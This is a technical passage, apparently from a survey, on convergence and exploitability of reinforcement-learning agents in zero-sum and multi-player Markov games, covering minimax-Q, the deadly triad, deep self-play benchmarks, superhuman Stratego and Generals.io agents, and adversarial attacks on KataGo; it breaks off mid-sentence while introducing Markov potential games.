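A small game from Raghavan illustrates the procedure. Each player picks one of two actions. Player 1 receives 3 if both pick the first and 1 if both pick the second, and in either case they play again. If their choices differ, she receives nothing and the game moves to a state worth zero. The discount factor is 0.5. If v is the current estimate of the game's value, the next estimate is the value of a table with 3 + 0.5v and 1 + 0.5v on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Starting from 0, the estimates are 0.75, 0.977 and 1.043, and they approach 1.070. The error falls by about 70% each time, more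 than the guaranteed 50%.

*Minimax-Q*, which Littman introduced in 1994 in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, doesn't need to know the payoffs or transition probabilities. After each move, it updates one entry of the table:

$$Q(s,a,b)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a,b)+\alpha\,[\,r+\gamma\,\mathrm{val}\,Q(s')\,].$$

Szepesvári and Littman (1999), in *A Unified Analysis of Value-Function-Based Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, proved a general theorem that covers this kind of learner. It reduces the problem of proving that a method converges when it updates one entry at a time to proving that a simpler method, which updates all entries together, converges. The conditions on exploration and step sizes are the same as for tabular Q-learning, but with pairs of actions instead of single actions.

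Littman tested minimax-Q on a soccer game played on a 4×5 grid, with a table of 19,000 entries. After a million steps, he froze each learned policy and trained a challenger to beat it. A converged policy would have won about half its games. The two minimax-Q policies won 35% and 37.5%, so they were still short of equilibrium. Two policies from ordinary Q-learning, which ignores the opponent's actions and always picks its own highest-valued action, never won.

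### Why approximation breaks the proof

A network can't store every possible table, so after each application of T, training fits the network to the new targets, which roughly means projecting them onto the set of tables it can represent. Lagoudakis and Parr (2013), in *Value Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, explain that the combined procedure still converges if the projection never increases the error measure that T shrinks. But T shrinks the largest error over all states, while a least-squares projection is only guaranteed not to increase a weighted average of squared errors. They conclude that the guarantees for minimax-Q with function approximation are "essentially none", the same as for Q-learning with function approximation.

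*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) analyses a very small example of the problem that Tsitsiklis and Van Roy published in 1997. State A always leads to state B, and B leads back to itself. All rewards are zero, so both states are worth zero. The learner has a single weight w and estimates the value of A as w and the value of B as 2w, so both estimates are exactly right when w = 0. Neither player has a choice to make, so T multiplies the next state's value by γ.

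With γ = 0.9 and w = 1, the estimates are 1 for A and 2 for B, and T turns both into 1.8. The largest error falls from 2 to 1.8, as the proof guarantees. But the learner can't represent 1.8 for both states. The best least-squares fit is w = 1.08, which gives 1.08 for A and 2.16 for B, so the largest error is now bigger than at the start. Every further round multiplies this error by 1.08.

The same thing can happen to an agent that learns from individual moves. If it updates only at A, with a step size of 0.1, then

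$$w\leftarrow w+0.1\,(0.9\times 2w-w)=1.08\,w.$$

The factor matches the previous one by coincidence. After 100 updates, w is about 2,200 times its starting value. Each update moves the estimate for A towards its target, but the target also depends on w and moves away 1.8 times as fast.

### The deadly triad

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook uses the term *deadly triad* for the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping (training on targets that contain other estimates) and off-policy data. Data are *off-policy* if they come from a different policy than the one whose value the agent is estimating. Removing any one of the three fixes the problem in the example. With a separate number for each state, an update at A would not change the value of B, so the target would stay fixed. Without bootstrapping, the target would be the actual total reward, which is zero, and w would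 shrink by 10% per update. With on-policy data, the agent would make most of its updates at B, where each one multiplies w by 0.96. Nine updates at B and one at A would together reduce w by about 25%.

In 1995, Leemon Baird published a counterexample in which the weights of a linear function approximator grow without limit. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), it has six states, and five of them lead to the sixth under the policy that the agent is evaluating. The agent samples all six equally often, although the policy would spend most of its time in the sixth. Baird also proposed a fix, gradient descent on the squared difference between the two sides of the value equation. This converges, but generally to different values.

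Removing one of the three ingredients does not always prevent divergence, although the survey says that any two are safe together and uses this to explain the success of TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that learned from its own games and so had on-policy data. For on-policy data, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a guarantee against divergence only with linear function approximation, and *Learning to Play* (2026) cites an example of on-policy training that diverges. Lagoudakis and Parr point out that even a linear learner can diverge if its targets contain a maximum over actions, as they do in Q-learning. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, these failures occur because bootstrapping methods typically don't minimize any fixed objective. Two players who each follow their own gradients have the same problem.

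### What opponents add

An opponent can make a learner's data off-policy even if the learner does nothing differently. Suppose that in state B player 2 chooses between staying there and ending the game, with all rewards still zero. Minimax-Q assumes she will pick whichever is worse for player 1. If the learner correctly values ending the game at 0 but w is −1, it values staying at −2 and therefore uses −2 as the value of B. As before, each update at A multiplies w by 1.08, and each update after player 2 stays multiplies it by 0.96. The error shrinks by about 25% per game if she stays nine times per game, but grows by 8% per game if she learns to end the game at once.

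Littman saw a milder form of this in his soccer experiment. The policy trained against another learner did slightly better, which he attributed to a strong opponent leading play into the important states. With a replay buffer, the data also include games against opponents whose policies have since changed.

A small error in the values can also completely change a strategy. Suppose player 2 pays player 1 the amounts in this table:

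| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | x |
| Bottom | 0 | 1 |

If x is 0.99, player 2's equilibrium strategy is to play Right 99% of the time. If x is 1.01, Top is better than Bottom for player 1 whatever player 2 does, so player 2 expects Top and always plays Left. An error of 0.02 in one entry is therefore enough to move her from almost always playing Right to always playing Left.

She loses little from this mistake in the matrix game itself. If x is really 0.99 and she always plays Left, she loses 1 per game instead of about 0.99. In general, a player whose estimates are all within ε of the truth loses at most 2ε by solving the estimated table instead of the true one. But if Left and Right lead to different parts of a larger game, the training data suddenly come from different states, and player 1 has to learn to respond to a different strategy. Training on the new states may also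 make the network's value estimates for the old states less accurate.

### How errors build up over a long game

Errors made late in a game also affect earlier decisions. If every update adds an error of up to ε, the errors passed back from later states can add up to

$$\varepsilon+\gamma\varepsilon+\gamma^2\varepsilon+\cdots=\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

A player who relies on these values can lose up to twice the discounted error at each move, and the losses add up over the game in the same way. Perolat, Scherrer and colleagues (2015), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, analyse three standard algorithms and show that after many iterations the policy's guaranteed payoff falls short of the game's value by at most

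$$\frac{2\gamma\,\varepsilon+\varepsilon'}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where ε′ is the error in solving the matrix games. With γ = 0.99, an error of ε in the values can cost up to 19,800ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible total is 100, and guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 requires ε to be about 0.00005, even with every matrix game solved exactly.

Lagoudakis and Parr give a related bound for a finished set of values. If ε is the largest change that one more exact application of T would make to any entry, the minimax policy based on those values loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 200ε for γ = 0.99. They note that ε is essentially impossible to compute in a large game, so the bound can't guarantee a particular agent's performance.

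Both bounds use the largest error in any state, but a network is trained to minimize the average error over its training data. Perolat and colleagues also prove a bound for average errors, which includes a *coverage coefficient*. This coefficient measures how much more likely a state could be in play than in the training data, under any sequence of policies the players might use. Suppose training visits a state once in a million moves, but an opponent can force play into it. The average error could then be as low as 0.0001 even if the error in that state is 100. A single agent needs accurate values only in states that its own policies can reach, but a player in a game also needs them wherever an opponent might take it.

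*On the Use of Non-Stationary Strategies for Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* proves better bounds for policies that change from one time step to the next. These bounds also contain a coverage coefficient.

### What theorists can prove for restricted function classes

Some kinds of approximation keep the contraction. Lagoudakis and Parr describe Geoffrey Gordon's *averagers*, which estimate each state's value as a weighted average of stored values. An averager's estimate can't exceed its largest target. A neural network's estimate can, as the least-squares fit's did when it turned targets of 1.8 into an estimate of 2.16.

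Lagoudakis and Parr also prove convergence with linear function approximation for a special "opt-out" game. Two players, such as business partners with buy-out options, repeatedly choose whether to continue or leave. Their choices together determine whether the game ends and what each player receives. While the game continues, neither player can influence which state comes next, so the opponent can't steer play towards states that the learner rarely sees.

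More recent theorems cover much broader games but need stronger assumptions about the learner. In *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation* (October 2026), Zhou and Wei credit earlier papers by Huang and colleagues and by Jin and colleagues with guarantees for ordinary zero-sum games and general function classes. They extend this approach to games in which the transition probabilities may differ from those seen in training.

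The algorithm keeps every function in its class whose values are consistent with the data so far. From these it picks the one that assigns the highest value to the starting state, solves the resulting matrix games and plays the solutions. It occasionally has one player deviate to reach states that the current pair of policies would avoid. When the transition probabilities match those in training, the total shortfall after K episodes grows like √K, so the average shortfall per episode goes to zero. In the linear case, the difficulty of exploration depends mainly on the number of features, d, rather than the number of states.

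Three of the assumptions are hard for deep agents to meet. *Completeness* requires that applying T to any function in the class gives a function that is also in the class, or very close to it. This is a stronger requirement than being able to represent the correct answer. The learner with estimates w and 2w can represent the correct values exactly, but it fails completeness because T produces two equal values. A larger network may not fix this, because the condition must then hold for more functions. Nobody can check every possible setting of a large network's parameters.

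The theorems also require good coverage of the relevant states, which is difficult to verify when the opponent's actions partly determine which states are reached. Finally, they assume an *optimization oracle*, a procedure that reliably finds the best function in the class. For a neural network, the oracle would have to find the most optimistic parameters that fit the data, which gradient descent is not guaranteed to do.

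Even with all of these assumptions, Zhou and Wei's result doesn't guarantee an equilibrium, as they acknowledge. Their regret compares the value of the game with what player 1 earns against the policy trained alongside hers. For example, two players who cycle through rock, paper and scissors together tie every round, so they have zero regret by this measure. Their theorem for general function classes also depends on several assumptions, and they describe the linear case as their main fully specified result for large games.

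In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Zhang, Yang and Başar described deep multi-agent learning as an area with little theory. More theory exists now, but most of it still doesn't cover the networks that people train. For example, *Deep SOR Minimax Q-learning for Two-player Zero-sum Game* (2025) proposes a version of minimax-Q with deep networks but analyses its convergence only with linear function approximation.

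### Divergence and bias in practice

The most direct evidence on how often deep agents diverge comes from single-agent Atari games. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of the deep Q-network on 57 games, with 336 settings per game and three runs per setting. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and the discount factor was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. The researchers recorded how often an agent's estimates exceeded this limit.

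They did so in 61% of runs with plain Q-learning, and estimates frequently rose above a million. But no run diverged without limit, and the estimates typically fell back below 100. The two-state example behaves the same way if the learner can also adjust a second parameter, which shifts both features. Its estimates grow rapidly at first and then converge to zero.

The share of plain Q-learning runs with impossible values depended on all three parts of the triad:

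| Change | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Steps of real reward before bootstrapping, from 1 to 10 | From 94% to 21% |
| Size of the network, from small to larger | From 53% to 67% |
| Preference for replaying moves with large errors, from none to strong | From 52% to 77% |

Larger networks were less stable under plain Q-learning, although they also played better. The researchers had expected them to be more stable, because larger networks can behave more like tables. Using more real reward in the targets helped, which suggests that in short games an agent could simply wait for the final result. In a 20-move game, this removes the need to bootstrap but makes the targets noisier.

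*Target networks* are another common remedy. The agent computes its targets from an old copy of its network and replaces the copy only occasionally, so an update can't immediately move its own target. The weight in the two-state example can still diverge. If the copy has weight w′ and the agent trains only at A, w moves towards 1.8w′, so the weight can grow by a factor of up to 1.8 with each new copy. In the Atari experiments, however, the methods that bootstrapped from a target network were the most stable.

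Part of this instability comes from *overestimation*. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The higher of the two estimates averages 0.5, and bootstrapping passes that error back to earlier states. *Double Q-learning* reduces the bias by choosing the action with one network and evaluating it with another. Combined with a target network, it produced impossible values in only about 10% of runs. In a matrix game, one player maximizes and the other minimizes, so the bias can go in either direction.

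On-policy training removes much of the mismatch between the data and the policy, but it can still leave a lasting error. Lagoudakis and Parr cite a bound for a linear learner that evaluates a fixed policy from on-policy data. The learner converges, but its average error can be up to 1/√(1 − γ²) times the smallest error any setting of its weights could achieve, or about seven times for γ = 0.99.

*Clipped updates*, used in proximal policy optimization (PPO) and widely adopted with it, limit how much the policy changes with each batch of data. With a common setting, an action that starts with a probability of 0.5 gets no further upward push once it passes 0.6. This keeps the data close to on-policy while the agent reuses them. But the probability can still go from 0.5 to nearly 1 in four batches if they all push the same way. Clipping the policy also doesn't correct a biased value estimate.

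Lasting bias is probably a more common failure than outright divergence in current deep agents. *Qgraph-bounded Q-learning* (2020) reports that deep methods seem to produce unrealistic values without diverging completely. This evidence is several years old and comes from single-agent settings. The Atari test also misses smaller errors, since achievable values are usually far below 100.

In single-agent problems, a biased value estimate can be harmless. Some Atari agents with estimates around 1,000 still played fairly well, probably because the best action still had the highest estimate. A player who needs a mixed strategy has to estimate the sizes of the payoffs correctly as well as their order. Suppose player 1 receives 3 if both players choose their first action, 1 if both choose their second, and nothing otherwise. Her best strategy is to play the first action a quarter of the time, which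 guarantees an expected payoff of 0.75. If her network estimates the 3 as 9, the payoffs are still in the correct order, but she plays the first action only a tenth of the time and guarantees only 0.3.

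## How close to equilibrium do trained deep agents come?

No theorem gives a useful bound on the exploitability of a large trained network, so researchers have to measure it. They can do this exactly in games with up to a few tens of millions of information sets. In those games, the best deep agents are far less exploitable than the worst possible strategy, but far more exploitable than the strategies tabular methods find. In larger games, researchers mostly know only how often an agent wins, which doesn't measure its exploitability.

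### Exact and approximate best responses

Measuring exploitability exactly requires finding the best response to the agent's policy. A program does this by working backwards from the ends of the game, weighting the hidden possibilities at each decision by how likely chance and the agent's policy are to produce them. Suppose a poker agent holds a strong or a weak hand with equal probability, and bets with every strong hand and half of its weak ones. After a bet, the hand is strong two times in three. If calling loses 2 chips against a strong hand and wins 2 against a weak one, it loses 0.67 chips on average. Folding loses 1, so the best response is to call. If the agent bet with only a tenth of its weak hands, calling would lose about 1.64 and the best response would be to fold.

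This calculation needs the agent's probabilities at every information set, so Holeček and Lisý query the trained network at each one and enumerate all chance events instead of sampling them. Their result, *NashConv*, is the sum of what the two players could gain by deviating, which is twice the exploitability defined earlier.

Computing a best response quickly becomes infeasible as games grow. OpenSpiel, the standard software library for such research, ran out of memory on a 256-gigabyte machine when Rudolph and colleagues tried it on games with millions of information sets. Their own program stores strategies in sequence form, which is about a thousand times more compact than the game tree, and found best responses in the same games in 11 to 47 seconds. No such program could handle no-limit hold'em, which has 10¹⁶¹ information sets.

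In larger games, researchers can freeze the agent and train an attacker against it. This is an ordinary single-agent problem because the attacker's opponent no longer changes. If the attacker wins 0.1 per game on average over both seats, the agent's exploitability is at least 0.1, apart from sampling error. It could be much higher, since the attacker may have missed a better strategy. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) applies this method to Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Each attacker had three layers of 64 units and trained for a million steps. An attacker that small can expose simple weaknesses, but failing to find any would be weak evidence that Solly has no weaknesses.

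The test that takes the least compute is to play agents against each other, but its results can be circular. Suppose agent A mostly plays rock, B mostly plays paper and C mostly plays scissors. B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, although all three are equally exploitable. A researcher who develops B and tests it only against A will report an improvement.

Until recently, these weaker tests were the only ones available for large games. Rudolph and colleagues list the games in which earlier papers reported exact exploitability, and the largest had 24,576 information sets. Many papers used only Leduc hold'em, which has 936. An agent can visit each one many times, so success in Leduc is weak evidence that an agent will play well in situations it has never seen.

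### Seven algorithms on five games

Rudolph and colleagues' benchmark uses five two-player zero-sum games. Four are versions of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. In the classical versions (Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and Dark Hex), a player who tries an occupied cell chooses again, while in the "abrupt" versions she loses her turn. The fifth is Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player. Each game has between 6 million and 27 million *information states*. An information state is everything a player has observed and done up to a decision, so there is one for each information set.

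Rudolph and colleagues compared seven deep learning algorithms. Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) is based on fictitious play, and ESCHER is based on counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is a version of double oracle that finds each best response with deep reinforcement learning. Regularized Nash dynamics (R-NaD) learns with a moving reference policy. They call the other three "generic" policy gradient methods because these need few or no components designed for games. The three are magnetic mirror descent (MMD), proximal policy optimization (PPO) and phasic policy gradient (PPG), a variant of PPO with a separate training phase for values.

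For each algorithm and game, they drew 50 random settings, mostly by multiplying each default value by a power of two between 1/8 and 8. They ran every setting with three random seeds, for a total of 5,250 runs. They then reran the best five settings for each algorithm and game with ten new seeds, for another 1,750 runs. The best of 50 settings probably scored well partly by luck, and using new seeds removes that bias. All 7,000 runs lasted 10 million steps and used networks with three layers of 512 units.

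The three generic methods had the lowest exploitability and were roughly equal to one another. NFSP and R-NaD approached or matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. PSRO was mostly uncompetitive, and ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game. Matches between the trained agents gave a similar ranking.

Rudolph and colleagues plot the final exploitability of each algorithm but give numerical values for only some. The table below compares PSRO with two tabular solvers that ran for 512 iterations. The PSRO columns show exploitability at the best tenth of its 50 settings and at the median setting. An exploitability of 1 is the worst possible.

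| Game | Information states | Tabular fictitious play | Tabular discounted CFR | PSRO, best tenth | PSRO, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Hex | 6.1 million | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 27.3 million | 0.193 | 0.0010 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 6.0 million | 0.102 | 0.0004 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 23.3 million | 0.287 | 0.0004 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

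The appendix with the tabular results defines exploitability without the factor of one half, so those figures may need halving. Halving them wouldn't change the comparison much.

PSRO's poor results don't seem to come from training each best response too briefly. When Rudolph and colleagues trained each response on 20 times as many games, the score at the best tenth in Abrupt Dark Hex rose from 0.75 to 0.93. With a fixed budget of steps, training each response for longer means training fewer of them.

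MMD's reported approximate exploitability, measured with trained attackers, is about 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 in Abrupt Dark Hex. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, an average of 0.20 is equivalent to the attacker winning 60% of games and losing 40%. These figures are lower bounds, yet they are hundreds of times larger than those for discounted CFR.

The comparison favors the tabular solver, which works through the whole game in every iteration. A deep agent that takes 10 million steps can visit at most 37% of the information states in Abrupt Dark Hex. In the remaining states, it has to rely on what its network learned from the ones it visited.

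In Dark Hex, the first player has a deterministic strategy that always wins. Because the second player loses to this strategy whatever she does, exploitability depends only on the first player's policy, which doesn't need to be random. This may be why several PSRO settings found an exact equilibrium on some seeds, although they failed on others.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

Rudolph and colleagues don't claim to have proved that generic policy gradient methods are better. Four of their five games are similar, and the algorithms' ranking varied between games. They tested one algorithm from each game-theoretic family, although dozens of variants exist, and better settings may lie outside the range they searched. Preliminary runs suggested that every algorithm was still improving after 10 million steps, so a slower method might eventually catch up.

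The researchers also had a stake in the result. They were testing their hypothesis that the generic methods would do well, and one of them, Samuel Sokota, led the work that introduced MMD. They ask readers to scrutinize their tuning and have released their code and full list of settings.

The search may have favoured the generic methods because their starting values were closer to good ones, although it covered a wide range around each value. PPO's *entropy bonus*, a reward for keeping the policy random, started from a value that had already worked for MMD in games of this kind. Many of NFSP's starting values came from an example for Leduc hold'em, a game thousands of times smaller than those tested.

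Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, provide a partial check. They trained PPO, PPG and MMD on versions of three of the games and got lower exploitability than Rudolph and colleagues had reported. Each run used about 4 million games. The tic-tac-toe and Hex games take at least five moves to win, so those runs lasted well over 10 million steps, and longer training may explain part of the improvement there. They didn't retrain NFSP, PSRO or ESCHER, so they didn't test whether those methods would also have improved.

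Their main contribution concerns noise in PPO's estimates of how good an action is. Suppose player 1 in matching pennies chooses heads while her opponent plays the equilibrium mix. Heads is worth 0 on average, but PPO's usual estimate depends on which side the opponent showed, so it can be +1 or −1 even if the value network is perfect. This noise tends to fade in a single-agent problem as the policy settles on one action, but it persists in a game with a mixed equilibrium because good players keep randomizing.

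Fan and Farina train a network to estimate the value of each action with all hidden information visible. They then average over later actions, weighted by their probabilities, instead of relying on the sampled ones. In the example, this always gives the correct value, ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0. With this change, exploitability was at least 15% lower than for their best baseline in each of the three games, with about 5% more computation. They note that no general convergence theorem covers their method or PPO when the policy is a nonlinear network.

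### Did theory predict the winners?

In one sense, a convergence proof for the tabular case seems to be a poor guide to how well an algorithm will perform once networks replace its exact steps. Discounted CFR is among the best tabular solvers in these games, yet ESCHER, which also derives from CFR, did badly. PSRO and NFSP derive from algorithms that provably reach equilibrium when every best response is exact. PPO beat ESCHER, PSRO and NFSP, even though plain policy gradient learning cycles even in matching pennies.

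But the winners also have a lot in common with an algorithm that has a proof. MMD maximizes expected payoff while penalizing distance from a reference policy and distance from the current policy. PPO's entropy bonus has the same effect as the first penalty if the reference is uniform. With n actions and entropy H(π) = −Σ π(a) ln π(a),

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\text{uniform})=\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{1/n}=\ln n-H(\pi).$$

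Since ln n is constant, rewarding entropy is the same as penalizing distance from the uniform policy. PPO's clipping replaces the second penalty because it discourages large policy changes.

The strongest evidence for this reading is the effect of the entropy bonus. Averaged over all the games, the generic methods did best with an entropy coefficient between 0.05 and 0.2, but the defaults in seven popular libraries lie between 0 and 0.01. Earlier researchers who used PPO as a baseline may therefore have set the entropy bonus too low to stop the learners from circling, and concluded that PPO didn't work in these games.

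The evidence that small policy updates matter is weaker. Rudolph and colleagues cite research suggesting that clipping and similar mechanisms don't reliably control update size. R-NaD's results also weaken the case, because it usually did worse than PPO even though it regularizes its policies and its exact version has a convergence proof.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *NashPG*, suspect that R-NaD's weakness is its update rule, which has been developed much less than ordinary policy gradients. They kept the moving reference policy but used a standard policy gradient method to train between changes of the reference. Their agents' exploitability was comparable to or lower than that of earlier methods in Leduc hold'em, Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. They prove that the exact version of their procedure gets strictly closer to equilibrium each time it replaces the reference, but they claim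 no guarantee for the version with neural networks.

A fixed entropy bonus moves the equilibrium the agent learns. In a one-shot game with nine actions and a uniform reference, the bound α ln n allows exploitability of up to 0.11 for α = 0.05 and 0.44 for α = 0.2, even if the agent learns perfectly. This bound applies only roughly to PPO, because PPO rescales its advantage estimates and these games have many moves. Still, some of the remaining exploitability may come from the bonus rather than from errors in the networks.

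### Superhuman play in Stratego and Generals.io

The strongest recent agents for large games with hidden information use the same kind of method. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky et al., 2026) describes Ataraxos, an agent for Stratego. Each player in Stratego secretly arranges 40 pieces, and there are more than 10³³ possible arrangements. DeepNash, the earlier R-NaD agent, had reached expert level in the game but had not beaten the best humans.

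Ataraxos learns by self-play with a regularized policy gradient. It starts with strong regularization and large updates, then reduces both during training. This follows the tabular theory of MMD, in which weaker regularization towards the reference policy requires smaller steps to keep learning stable. A separate network learns to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos samples possible arrangements from this network, plays out candidate moves under each one, and uses the results to update its policy once more for that decision.

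In 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer knew that it wouldn't adapt to him, and he had three weeks to look for weaknesses. He earned $100 for each win and $50 for each draw on top of a fixed fee. At that year's world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees. Training cost a few thousand dollars.

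In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) used a simpler method to train an agent for Generals.io, an online strategy game. Two players expand their armies across a grid, seeing only the cells near their own territory, and try to capture each other's base. The agent trained for seven days on four GPUs, using PPO with an entropy bonus that shrank over time. It played only against its current self, not past versions, and its reward depended only on whether it won or lost.

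Over two months on the public ladder, the agent won 946 of 1,147 rated games and led all ten weekly standings. It beat the two highest-rated humans 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. When an earlier Generals.io agent was trained by self-play with the same simple reward, its developers found that it learned an overly aggressive, exploitable strategy, so they added hand-designed rewards to prevent this.

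Like the Ataraxos team, Straka and colleagues deployed a running average of the network's parameters instead of the final network. Each iteration contributed 0.1% to the average, so the average covered roughly the last 1,000 iterations. In three large training runs, they played the averaged network against the latest one at regular intervals. The averaged network was weaker at first because it still contained a large share of the untrained starting parameters. From 4,000 iterations onwards it was always ahead, by an average of 65 Elo points, or about 59% of games won. After 39,000 iterations the lead was 32 points, or about 55% of games won.

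This result gives only limited support to the theorems about average strategies, because those theorems require an average of policies over all of training, and the average here is of parameters over a small fraction of it. Straka and colleagues suggest that averaging smooths out abrupt changes and preserves responses to strategies that the current network no longer encounters. Preserving those responses would make the agent harder to exploit, but games against the latest network don't test this, since that network may be far from a best response to the agent.

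Neither paper's main text reports exploitability, exact or approximate. Computing it exactly is infeasible for games of this size. Estimating it by training an attacker against Ataraxos would take a lot of compute, because Ataraxos searches before every move. This approach looks more practical for Generals.io, where Straka and colleagues have released a simulator that runs over 40 million turns per second on one GPU.

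### Blind spots in Go

An agent with an outstanding record can still be highly exploitable. KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned by self-play with search and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, first released in 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained attackers against a frozen copy of KataGo. Their attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. If the attacker played both colours equally often, KataGo's exploitability was at least 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94, close to the maximum of 1.

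The attacker is weak enough at Go that human amateurs can beat it. It lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until the ring can no longer be saved. The same attack worked against other strong Go programs, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

Gradient learners tend to circle a mixed equilibrium, but this can't explain KataGo's weakness, because neither player needs to mix in Go. Like Hex, Go has no hidden information or chance, so a program with unlimited time could work backwards from finished games, choose the best move in every position, and obtain a deterministic strategy that guarantees the value of the game.

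The more likely explanation is poor generalization. Two copies of KataGo that never try to build and attack such rings produce little data about them, so nothing corrects the network's errors there. Search doesn't necessarily help, because it uses the same network to judge the positions it reaches. A tabular learner wouldn't have this weakness once it had updated every position often enough, but no agent can visit more than a tiny fraction of the positions in Go. Agents trained by self-play in Go might still forget old strategies or cycle between strategies for other reasons, so the attack doesn't fully separate poor generalization from these problems. It does show that a superhuman agent can be highly exploitable in a game without hidden information.

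In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. They trained KataGo on hand-built positions containing the attack, alternated between training new attackers and training the defender to beat them, and trained an agent with a different kind of network, a vision transformer. Some of the defences worked against the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring.

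The alternating defence resembles the double oracle algorithm, but its attackers are only approximate best responses, and its defender is a single network that has to generalize from the attacks it has seen. Even with exact responses, a game as large as Go could need an impractical number of rounds. Ring attacks persisted, which suggests that the defenders learned to stop particular versions without learning the general principle.

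Agents for Stratego and Generals.io need both to randomize well and to respond sensibly in situations that self-play rarely produces. Their regularization addresses the first need, but the theory behind it assumes accurate value estimates in every situation, so regularization does not help with the second.

### Win records and exploitability

Exploitability depends on how much the best possible opponent would win, so a match against one opponent can only estimate a lower bound on it. Niemeijer won one and lost 15 of 20 games against Ataraxos, an average of −0.7 per game with draws counted as zero. That bound is uninformative because exploitability can never be below zero.

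A rare weakness can barely affect an agent's win rate. Suppose an agent wins 90% of its ordinary games but always loses from a position that arises once in 10,000 of them. Fixing the weakness would raise its win rate by about 0.01 percentage points. But an opponent who can force that position every time would win every game.

Even a draw against an equilibrium player can be poor evidence that an agent is close to equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock breaks even against the uniform mix but is as exploitable as possible. Low exploitability doesn't guarantee a good record against weak players either, since the uniform mix only breaks even against someone who always plays rock. Rudolph and colleagues observe that agents with low exploitability do tend to win reliably in complex games, where opponents make mistakes that lose ground against almost any sound strategy.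 The attacks on KataGo show that winning reliably doesn't guarantee low exploitability.

Match results can also be noisy. Fan and Farina's poker agent played a million hands of no-limit hold'em against Slumbot, a strong poker program, and won 33 ± 19 thousandths of a big blind per hand. They don't consider this a decisive win.

Results against determined opponents still give some evidence about an agent's weaknesses. The top-rated Generals.io player won 26% of 256 games against an unchanging agent, so he didn't find any weakness that a strong human could easily exploit again and again. But KataGo was also far stronger than any human, and a program that researchers trained to look for its mistakes still found some. A well-resourced attacker trained against the frozen agent is a much harder test than a human opponent. A successful attack proves that the agent is exploitable, but the agent may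 still be far from equilibrium if the attack fails, because only a full best response can put an upper limit on exploitability.

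## What survives with more than two players, or with people among them?

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy earns at least the value of the game on average against any opponent, however that opponent learned to play. In other games, even an agent that has converged perfectly to an equilibrium has no such guarantee.

Two drivers meet on a narrow road. Each scores 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise, so both conventions are Nash equilibria. An agent that trains against a copy of itself and converges exactly to "left" can't gain by deviating against that copy, but it scores 0 every time among people who keep right. Equilibrium strategies are interchangeable in a two-player zero-sum game, but here two drivers following different equilibria both score 0. The best average score a driver can guarantee is 0.5, by tossing a coin to choose a side.

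The protection also disappears in zero-sum games with three players. Suppose each player shows heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two pays each of them 1. If all three show heads, nobody gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium, and everyone scores 0. But a player who keeps showing heads loses 2 per round if the other two show tails. Even a player who tosses a coin loses 1 per round on average if the other two always match each other.

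An agent can fail by never converging, or by converging to a different equilibrium from the one the other players are playing. The usual measure of error with several players is the *Nash gap*, the most that any one player could gain by deviating alone. It detects the first failure but not the second, because it is calculated with the agent's training partners. Pairing agents from separate training runs is a simple check for the second.

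### Games with a potential

Gradient learners converge easily in the driving game. Let x be 1 if the first driver always keeps left, −1 if she always keeps right, and 0 if she tosses a coin, and define y in the same way for the second driver. Each expects to score (1 + xy)/2. This is the xy payoff from matching pennies, except that both players now want it to be large. Apart from a constant factor, gradient learning gives

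$$\frac{dx}{dt}=y,\qquad\frac{dy}{dt}=x,$$

so x + y grows exponentially and x − y shrinks exponentially until the drivers reach the edge of the permitted range. If x + y is positive at the start, both end up keeping left, and if it is negative, both end up keeping right. Drivers who start at x = 0.2 and y = −0.1 settle on left, although the second initially leaned right. With random starting strategies, each convention wins half the time, so two agents from separate runs have a 50% chance of being incompatible.

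The driving game is a *potential game*, which means that a single function Φ of everyone's strategies tracks all the players' incentives. If one player changes her strategy, her payoff changes by exactly as much as Φ does. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, extend this idea to games with many states. In a *Markov potential game*,

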